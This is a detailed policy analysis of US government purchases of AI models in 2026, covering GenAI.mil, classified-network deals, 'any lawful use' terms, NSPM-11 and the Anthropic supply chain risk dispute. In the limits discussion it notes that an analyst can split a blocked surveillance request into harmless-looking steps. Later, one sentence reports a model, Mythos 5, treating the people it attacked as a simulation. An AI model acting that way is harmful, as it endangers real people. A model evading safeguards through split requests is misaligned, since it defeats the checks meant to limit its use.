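In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform intended to give all 3 million of its service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join, but staff could not use it until 31 August, when xAI's Grok also joined. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before ChatGPT's release. Claude had been on the original list, but Anthropic's dispute with the department kept it off the platform, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

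Google was therefore the only AI supplier on the platform for almost nine months. That is a large head start in a workforce of 3 million, and probably worth more to Google than the early contract payments.

Published user figures don't agree with one another:

| Date | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 80,000 | Staff using any generative AI |
| 1 May 2026 | Over 1.3 million | People who had used GenAI.mil |
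| 15 June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users" |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | People who had used GenAI.mil |
| 24 September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

The June figure of 1.5 million users (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) is very unlikely to describe daily use. In September James Mazol, a senior defence official, said that about 500,000 people used generative AI pretty much every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Mazol's total of 1.7 million also conflicts with the 2 million weekly users reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), unless Mazol was using an older count. By either total, more than half the department has tried the platform, but the half million regular users are a better guide to how much work now depends on it.

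Growth has strained supply. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference as Mazol that there was not enough computing capacity, and he wanted staff to use models of the right size for each job. This shortage makes the department more dependent on its suppliers than the contract values suggest.

### Impact Levels and the classified networks

The department grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. GenAI.mil runs at Impact Level 5, the highest grade for unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data and Level 7 top secret and other highly sensitive material. At these classified levels, the model has to run inside a closed government network, so a company can't serve it from its ordinary data centres.

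A company can avoid building all of this itself by placing its model with a firm that already has an approved system. Anthropic reached the classified networks first, through the data analysis company Palantir, and some Claude models have Level 4 and 5 authorisation through Amazon's government cloud. This is one reason the department wants agreements with cloud companies as well as developers.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on Level 6 and 7 networks. Air Force Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* listed seven companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle later became the eighth. The companies accepted "any lawful use" of their technology, a standard that Anthropic had resisted.

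These agreements are hard to judge as purchases. The department did not answer questions about the financial terms, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had authorisation for classified work. The announcement said the companies would "provide resources" for deployment, so it is unclear how much of the cost they were covering. In late September, Mazol was still saying that the department was going to extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks.

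The agreements also differ in importance. Cloud companies host models, while the agreements with developers determine how the military can use them, according to *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. An analyst who needs a leading model therefore has fewer than eight suppliers to choose from.

### What cooperation is worth to a company

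The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter. The full $200 million ceiling is 2% of that. Spread over the two-year agreement, it comes to $25 million a quarter, or 0.25%. The $2 million that the department committed at signing is 0.02%. A company of this size would not change how it releases a model for that money alone.

Ordinary sales to agencies appear to be worth more than defence sales. Anthropic estimates that its new OneGov discount will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40% of the list price, the full list price is $2.5 billion and governments would pay $1.5 billion. Over a little more than two years, that is $650 million to $700 million a year, more than three times the whole defence ceiling. The estimate is Anthropic's own and includes state and local buyers, and no agency has promised to spend anything, but the prospect of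 sales on this scale may explain why a company would sell at $1 for a year.

GenAI.mil could also become a good business, though several companies would share the revenue. At the monthly fee of $15 per user that OpenAI waived for OneGov, 500,000 regular users would bring in $90 million a year, and all 3 million staff $540 million.

The other rewards are harder to price, and the evidence for them is uneven:

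| Reward | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-on contracts | The law allows production work without a new competition | The four companies will get it |
| Sales to contractors | Lawyers advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic | Approved companies pick up those customers |
| Reputation | Companies advertise their government work | Private customers buy more because of it |
| Clearances and authorisations | ChatGPT needed months of testing for GenAI.mil | Companies already inside keep a lead over newcomers |
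| Influence over requirements | OpenAI ran a pilot with the department's AI office | The pilot shaped what the department asks for |
| Avoided exclusion | The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk | Other companies accepted terms partly from fear |

When the Defense Department excludes an AI product, the response of its contractors may matter most. Thousands of firms sell to the department, and many would rather use one AI system across the whole business than keep a separate one for military work. After an appeals court backed the department's removal of Claude from its supply chain, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Their advice shows how an exclusion can spread to customers the government never mentioned, though nobody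 has published a figure for any sales lost as a result.

A small risk of exclusion can outweigh a large contract. For example, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, about four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, might face a 10% chance of losing customers who provide 5% of its revenue if it refuses a government request. The expected loss in one year is 0.10 × 0.05 × $40 billion = $200 million, which equals the entire ceiling of the defence agreement. The 10% and 5% figures are invented for illustration.

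Standing up to a government customer can also help a company's reputation. Anthropic won support in Silicon Valley for standing up to the department, the New York Times reported, and a company that competes for scarce researchers may value that. Security clearances are a clearer advantage than reputation. Once a company has cleared engineers and an approved system, each further sale is cheaper, while a newcomer has to pay for both before it earns anything. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic's early arrival on classified networks had made it easier for the others to follow. The first company to enter may therefore also bear costs that its competitors avoid.

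### Dependence on one supplier

The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after the $1 offer. On 19 October 2026, with that offer about to end, the department gave notice that it would award Anthropic an interim contract without competition. It said it needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", and only Anthropic makes Claude.

Alder (2026) reported in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, read the notice as an apparent admission of dependence. The department had listed fairly general chatbot functions, such as drafting and summarising, which several companies offer. Tillipman's reading is hard to dispute. An agency can avoid any competition by defining its need as the product it already has. The department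 does plan to hold an open competition later and make awards to several companies, and the interim contract will prove worthwhile if that competition happens soon.

The Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, was able to switch. It had built its chatbot, Elsa, on Claude, and began moving it to Gemini earlier in 2026 after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic. Switching was probably easier because Elsa's users work in the agency's own interface, so they can keep their habits and saved projects when engineers replace the model. Staff who use Claude directly have to move everything themselves.

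Defence had the same problem on its classified networks, where Claude was at first the only frontier model. In May 2026, months after the order to stop using Claude, intelligence analysts still depended on it, and the move to ChatGPT and Gemini had run into technical problems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible". DeCesare (2026) noted in *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons* that the June national security memorandum, NSPM-11, reflects the same concern.

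An office that has built its work around one model can't switch quickly to another just because its department has contracts with several suppliers. It also needs to run some real work on a second model all the time. Kahn saw another benefit in this, because people who compare answers from different models learn how each one fails.

### Low prices and lock-in

Tillipman warned in March 2026 that the real costs of the OneGov offers would come later, once agencies had lost their bargaining power. She thinks the problem is mostly habit, because people dislike moving their projects. She said she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account.

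A supplier can charge more than an equally good rival if users are used to its product, because switching takes them time. Suppose switching costs the agency s per user, and the agency expects to use the new product for T months. Switching saves money only if the present supplier charges over s/T more per user per month than the rival. If each user loses four hours at $60 an hour, s is $240. Over the 27 months of OpenAI's agreement, the supplier can charge almost $9 more per user per month before switching would save the agency money. If the agency owns the interface, as with Elsa, and each user loses only one hour, the figure falls to about $2.20.

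The 2026 renewal terms were better than feared. OpenAI offered a 50% discount and Anthropic 40%, both with no minimum spend, while three other companies still charged less than 50 cents per agency. Competition evidently gave GSA some leverage. But discounts from list prices make the deals look better than they are, because an agency that paid $1 for the year now pays for every token. Anthropic reports that use in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year, so the bill can still be very large even at a discount.

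Taking the tools away has drawbacks too. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency ends a contract to save money, its staff may put agency documents into their personal AI accounts.

Agencies can best deal with these problems before the first order, when the company is still trying to gain users. An agency can ask for a written renewal price, the right to export projects and instructions in a format other products can read, and a spending limit that stops use until an official raises it. GSA's one-year review of the OpenAI agreement will be useful only if agencies have a tested alternative by then.

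### Political favour and test results

Companies would have a strong reason to cooperate with testers if governments rewarded good test results when buying AI, but there is little public sign that governments do this. In May 2026 the Defense Department signed agreements for classified networks with four of the five developers that had testing agreements with CAISI, counting SpaceX as xAI, and left out the fifth, Anthropic. It also signed with Nvidia and Reflection AI, which were not among the five.

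No published test explains the omission. Some Claude models had passed the security checks for sensitive military data, and analysts were using Claude on classified networks at the time. The dispute was about terms of use. A customer may properly choose another supplier because it dislikes the terms, so that choice alone does not prove favouritism. In August, however, a federal judge found that the department had gone further and engaged in "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The appeals court in Washington later sided with the department, reading the law on supply chain security broadly.

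A company's standing can also depend on which official is speaking. Alder (2026) reported in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* that in early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael said the company was still a designated supply chain risk. Seven weeks later GSA signed its new agreement with Anthropic. Civilian buyers were evidently able to ignore the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which counts against the view that politics decides every award. A company planning its next year also has to follow relations between officials as closely as its own test scores.

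The appeals ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Outsiders learn of most disputes only when a company complains, so the problem may become harder to see.

GSA's memorandum with the testing centre already gives the government a way to connect tests with purchases. GSA could require a recent evaluation for every model on its price list and publish each evaluation's date and scope, even where the results must stay secret. An agency that rejected a well-tested model, or bought a badly tested one, would then have to record its reasons in the contract file, where auditors and courts could examine them.

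## Agreeing what the government may do with a model

Once an agency has chosen a model, it has to agree with the supplier on how its staff may use it. The Defense Department wants "any lawful use", a contract standard that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits set by the company. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require this standard of its suppliers, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic insisted on two exclusions and lost the department's business.

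### Four places to set a limit

A limit can come from the law, the contract, the company's usage policy (the rules it sets for its customers) or the safeguards that act on each request. Suppose the department has bought phone location records from a data broker. An analyst asks a model to identify the phones that were at a protest in Chicago and work out where their owners live.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | What happens to the request | How the limit can fail |
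|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress and the courts; the department, for its own directives | It may be legal, because the department bought the data | The law may not cover what AI has made easy |
| Contract | Both sides together | An any-lawful-use contract allows it if the law does; a ban on tracking Americans forbids it | The company may never learn of a breach |
| Usage policy | The company | A rule against surveillance forbids it | The contract can override the policy |
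| Safeguards | Whoever runs the model | The model refuses or a filter blocks it | The analyst can split the job into harmless-looking steps |

The legal answer is the least certain. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the department regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. The department's directives require intelligence work to have a defined foreign purpose. Intelligence work on a protest in Chicago probably would not meet that requirement, but the department can rewrite its directives.

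Only the safeguards can stop the analyst from getting an answer. The company can enforce the contract and the usage policy only afterwards, if it finds out about the request, and on a classified network it might not. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quoted one source who doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use, and another who said it could. But a filter that blocks this request might also block an analyst who is tracking foreign soldiers by their phones. The parties can also agree to remove safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems.

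### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policy for the military and refused only fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). This left many other uses open, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company would try to restrict some uses. Anthropic denies that one of its executives complained about the raid.

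In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi called the department's demand for "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language, but it soon became normal. The table compares the known positions.

| Company | Fully autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded if "mass" | Its public statements |
| OpenAI | Excluded where law or department policy requires human control | Excluded if deliberate, including with bought data | Contract extracts it published |
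| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | An unnamed source, February 2026 |
| Google | "Lawful operational use" | "Lawful operational use" | The department's announcement, May 2026 |

The May announcement also covered OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* (2026) took "lawful operational use" to mean that the military decides both what is lawful and what is operational, though the phrase alone doesn't establish that. In July, Warren complained that the department had told Congress nothing else about the contracts' terms. She asked whether all eight companies had the same wording, whether OpenAI still had its February terms, and whether the department had offered any of them something it had refused Anthropic.

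OpenAI has published more than the others. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The restrictions in the contract extracts are narrower. The extracts allow use for "all lawful purposes" and bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

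Department policy does not require a person to approve each shot an autonomous weapon fires. Directive 3000.09, the department's rules on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which a commander can exercise by deciding when and where to deploy the weapon. The contract clause by itself therefore adds little to what the department already prohibited.

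OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards, has staff with security clearances working alongside officials, and does not put models on devices such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. Not having one is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when it loses its radio link. But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Software like that could run in a data centre. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, so a company that wants to exclude them should write its own definition into the contract.

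The surveillance terms published on 28 February barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with data bought from companies, which would cover the analyst's request. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Because the ban covers only "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, it could still allow the military to pick up information about Americans while looking for something else.

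OpenAI also says that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The published extracts only partly support this. The sentence about testing gives the date of Directive 3000.09, but the sentence about human control gives no date. An unpublished clause may cover this, but the missing date became more important in June, when President Trump ordered a new version of the directive.

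OpenAI wrote that it didn't know why the department had accepted its limits and rejected Anthropic's. The likeliest reason is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy, so officials could accept them and still say that they could put the model to any lawful use. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply whatever the law allowed. The Decoder wrote that "all lawful purposes" left the department a lot of leeway, which presumably appealed to officials.

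### The government's argument

The case for any lawful use has four premises:

1. Elected officials, and the commanders under them, answer to the public for how the country uses force. Companies do not.
2. A supplier that can forbid some uses of a model is taking part in those decisions.
3. Commanders cannot negotiate with a supplier over individual uses, before or after an operation.
4. The law already limits what commanders may do.

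A supplier should therefore accept any lawful use and have no way to block an operation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* makes the first point by describing a chain of command from the American people through their president to the soldier. Officials told Axios that arguing over individual cases with Anthropic was unworkable.

The second premise can be challenged. If a contract excludes fully autonomous weapons from the start, the company decides nothing during an operation. Officials chose to sign that contract, and they can buy another model for the excluded use. The government can reply that nobody can foresee every operation, that words like "mass" are vague, and that the two sides might discover at a critical moment that they disagree. It can also point to early 2026, when Claude was the only model commanders had on the classified networks.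 This reply is strong against vague limits and dependence on one supplier, but much weaker against a precise exclusion when several suppliers are available, as they have been since May.

The fourth premise has a different problem because much of what restrains autonomous weapons is a directive, Directive 3000.09. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal objected that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise directives without asking Congress. "Any lawful use" then partly means any use that the department permits itself. The department must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes the same deadline for waivers. But this notice doesn't give the committees the power to veto a change.

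President Trump has promised more than the directive requires. In April, he told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). If that is settled policy, the department would give up little by putting it in a contract.

### The companies' argument

The companies that want limits start from different premises:

1. The law has not caught up with what AI makes possible.
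2. Current models are too unreliable for some lawful uses.
3. A seller may choose the terms on which it sells.

They conclude that a company may refuse those uses even when they are legal.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. Surveillance shows why old law can become inadequate even if it doesn't change. Location records on millions of people threatened privacy less when an analyst had to read them, because no agency had enough analysts to read them all.

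Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence but said that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. A source involved in the talks described the problem to Axios as a one-in-a-million chance that a model does something unpredictable. A weapon that defends a base against drones might have to judge 1,000 radar tracks a day. If each judgement independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of at least one error in N judgements is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ. One such weapon would make a million judgements in under three years, and a hundred would together make that many in ten days. In either case, the chance of at least one catastrophic error is 63%.

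The figures are only illustrative. People also shoot down the wrong aircraft, so the fair comparison is between the weapon and the human crew it would replace. But human errors are familiar, whereas Mythos 5 tended to treat the people it attacked as part of a simulation. A weapon that made this mistake could be dangerous even if it performed well on average.

An opponent can accept all this and still object to a company making the decision. They can argue that Congress should fill any gap in the law, that a company that fills it is making public policy without a mandate, and that the department can test its own weapons. Anthropic's best reply is that it sets no policy for anyone else. It declines to take part in two uses, and the department can use another company's model for them.

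The strength of that reply depends on the market. If one company is the only supplier, or all the leading developers refuse the same thing, their terms become national policy in practice. The second case could happen, since OpenAI wrote that several other frontier developers generally share its red lines. In February it also asked the department to offer its terms to every AI company, which would have spread one company's choices across the industry.

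Directive 3000.09 requires testing, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it doesn't set specific testing protocols for AI, which weakens the point about testing. Amodei's argument concerns the systems of "today", so it may not apply to later ones. A contract could reflect this by ending the exclusion once a model passes a test that both sides agreed on in advance. An exclusion for mass surveillance needs a different justification, because a more reliable model would make the surveillance more effective.

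### Leaving it to Congress

Both arguments support legislation. If elected officials should decide, Congress has a better claim to set general rules than a procurement office. If companies need limits because the law has gaps, a law that filled those gaps would remove much of the need. The Congressional Research Service lists options such as turning Directive 3000.09 into a statute, requiring more notifications, or cutting off funding for particular uses.

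Members of both parties see a problem. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) quotes Joni Ernst, a Republican, saying that policy is "where we probably lag behind". The administration wanted to raise the budget of one autonomous weapons group from $225 million to $55 billion. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that using AI to plan missions and targets "begs for legislative oversight", but he also warned against controls that cause missed opportunities.

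On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill with a fairly detailed set of rules. According to Liang, the draft would:

- let operators supervise an autonomous system, intervene and take manual control;
- require records of how a system selected its targets;
- create a register of failures and near misses;
- forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

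The draft also directs the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it regulates autonomous weapons without discouraging them. Testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than some rival bills, so it might not stop the analyst in Chicago.

The main objection to waiting for Congress is that it may act too late or not at all. The House committee's version was less substantial and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate's rules might not reach final passage. A statute can also become outdated. A contract can set rules until Congress acts, and the parties can agree that any exclusion lapses when Congress legislates on the same subject. That would answer the complaint that a company is overruling elected officials, although Congress might permit exactly what the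 company wanted to refuse.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, read it as a response to the dispute. The main clause of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on interference by suppliers, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The accompanying fact sheet also applies the approval condition to disabling and degrading, but the memorandum's wording is less clear.

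Removing a company's capability to switch off a model takes more than a promise, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can still switch it off. The government would have to hold a copy of the model and run it itself. Companies guard their models closely, so agencies may settle for a promise.

The clause is in tension with OpenAI's agreement, in which the company controls the safeguards, can update its filters and could end the contract if the government broke its terms. For a user, a new filter that blocks a request degrades the system. A contract could probably reconcile the two by fixing which version of the model the military uses, giving officials time to test each update, and requiring a transition period before any shutdown, so that a company could still leave but not in the middle of an operation.

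Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* (2026) argues that the clause conflicts with open-weight models, which anyone may modify and redistribute. The conflict seems smaller than the law firm suggests. Other people can change their own copies, but not the one on a classified network, and no supplier can switch that copy off. The government would mostly need to check that nobody tampered with the model before it arrived.

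The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies may end a contract for default, which means the company is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontractors, so a software firm could lose a supplier because of that supplier's behaviour elsewhere. Ward & Berry expects main contractors to demand stricter promises and audit rights from their subcontractors.

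Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, but the memorandum's text is narrower. A company that asks for an exclusion, gets it in writing and keeps to the contract has not obviously shown a pattern of bad conduct. However, the memorandum doesn't define a pattern or give companies rights they could enforce in court, so a cautious company might still drop its request.

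Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires them, such as for testing, sharing intelligence on threats, or work that a mission depends on. They must report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The text doesn't address renewal, so an agency that can't replace a model within a year should begin the replacement when it gets the exception.

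Two other provisions are more attractive to companies. Defence and intelligence agencies must change their buying processes so they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. Having several vendors also makes any one company's limits on use less of an obstacle. Agencies must also offer willing companies help with security, including intelligence on threats, joint exercises in attacking their models, staff vetting and protection for data centres. This help is partly meant to stop rivals from copying a model by training another one on its answers.

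The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one that came with a framework of prohibited and high-impact uses. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new document has no equivalent. Its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance adds little to the law. EPIC also notes that the document refers to the privacy of American citizens, although constitutional protections cover many non-citizens in the country too. Without the earlier rules, contracts have to set more of the limits on use, while the government is pressing companies to take limits out of them. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, was more positive about the updated policies and the plans to hire more technical staff.

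The follow-up guidance was to include a new Directive 3000.09, a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex by 3 September, and the new buying processes by 3 October. In early December there was still no public sign of any of them. The annex would be secret anyway, and the defence committees may know about changes to the directive that the public does not. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned in June that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement, so a delay is not necessarily bad. But until the directive appears, a company whose contract refers to "Department policy" can't be sure what it has agreed to.

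### The civilian contract clause

GSA has tried to write standard terms for the civilian agencies. Contracting officers would have had to put its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in every GSA contract for AI capabilities. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, suppliers would have granted an irrevocable licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including the vendor's own safety policies. Of the four places where a limit can go, the draft would have removed the usage policy and left little room for limits in the contract.

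The clause would also have applied to companies with no say over the model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells document analysis to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the clause, even though the firm had bought access on standard terms it couldn't negotiate.

GSA had planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts in the spring. After the draft drew a strong reaction from contractors, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the decision to a later update, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). It issued a revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision pulled back from the sweeping licence, and that GSA would have to give written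 notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. The revision also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for models from American companies.

The government relaxed its proposed terms for civilian agencies less than two weeks after NSPM-11 tightened the military's. The difference makes some sense, because a civilian agency can usually wait if it loses a chatbot for a day. The revised clause applies only where a language model processes government data, but PilieroMazza (2026) found its obligations far more detailed and enforceable for the contractors it does cover. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described its terms.

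## What happens when a company refuses the terms

In February 2026 Anthropic rejected terms that would have let the Defense Department use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a risk to national security, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The department could have just bought from a competitor instead. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how much of the government's response was legal.

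### From negotiation to ultimatum

The most detailed public account of what went wrong between Anthropic and the Department of Defense is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military work had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and for two years the department seemed content with them. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of its four frontier AI agreements.

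The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. Lin described the private talks as consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

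Two episodes left officials doubting whether Anthropic would leave its software running if it disliked an operation. Michael recalled that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael later described the offer as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the Venezuela raid, though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. A company that wants to allow exceptions would do better to let a named official grant them and report them afterwards, so that officials don't have to call the company during an operation.

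Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Compelling supply implies that the government needs Claude, which is hard to reconcile with designating Anthropic too dangerous to use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

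### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that nobody who did business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

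Civilian agencies moved quickly. GSA removed Claude from USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. An internal State Department instruction was to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

The paperwork came afterwards, starting with a four-page risk memo that Michael wrote, dated 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and by 6 March the department's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close here".

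### What a supply chain risk designation is

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from specified contracts. Congress created the power to address hidden threats, such as a foreign intelligence service planting malicious code in a component. Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic, and the courts decided the two cases based on the differences between those statutes.

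| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2011) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What it can cover | The department's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology more broadly |
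| Steps required | Consult officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure will do, and explain this to Congress | Consider less intrusive measures, and give the company notice and a chance to reply first unless the matter is urgent |
| Where a company can challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

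Both designations bind contractors as well as the department. Under § 3252, the secretary can exclude a company as a subcontractor and keep its products out of equipment that other firms supply for national security systems. The rules do not cover equipment that a contractor buys only incidentally to its contract. Section 3252 also does not let the secretary control other agencies' purchases or contractors whose work does not involve these systems. The government has conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for telling military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

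### Two lawsuits, and Claude still in use

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the challenge to the § 3252 designation and the two public orders went to Judge Lin in San Francisco, while review under the 2018 law goes directly to the US Court of Appeals for the DC Circuit. The DC Circuit case was therefore a separate case and not an appeal from Lin's court.

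The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked all the measures challenged before her, but on 8 April the DC Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the appeals judges expected Anthropic to suffer "some irreparable harm". But they thought a contained financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness" in a post that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted.

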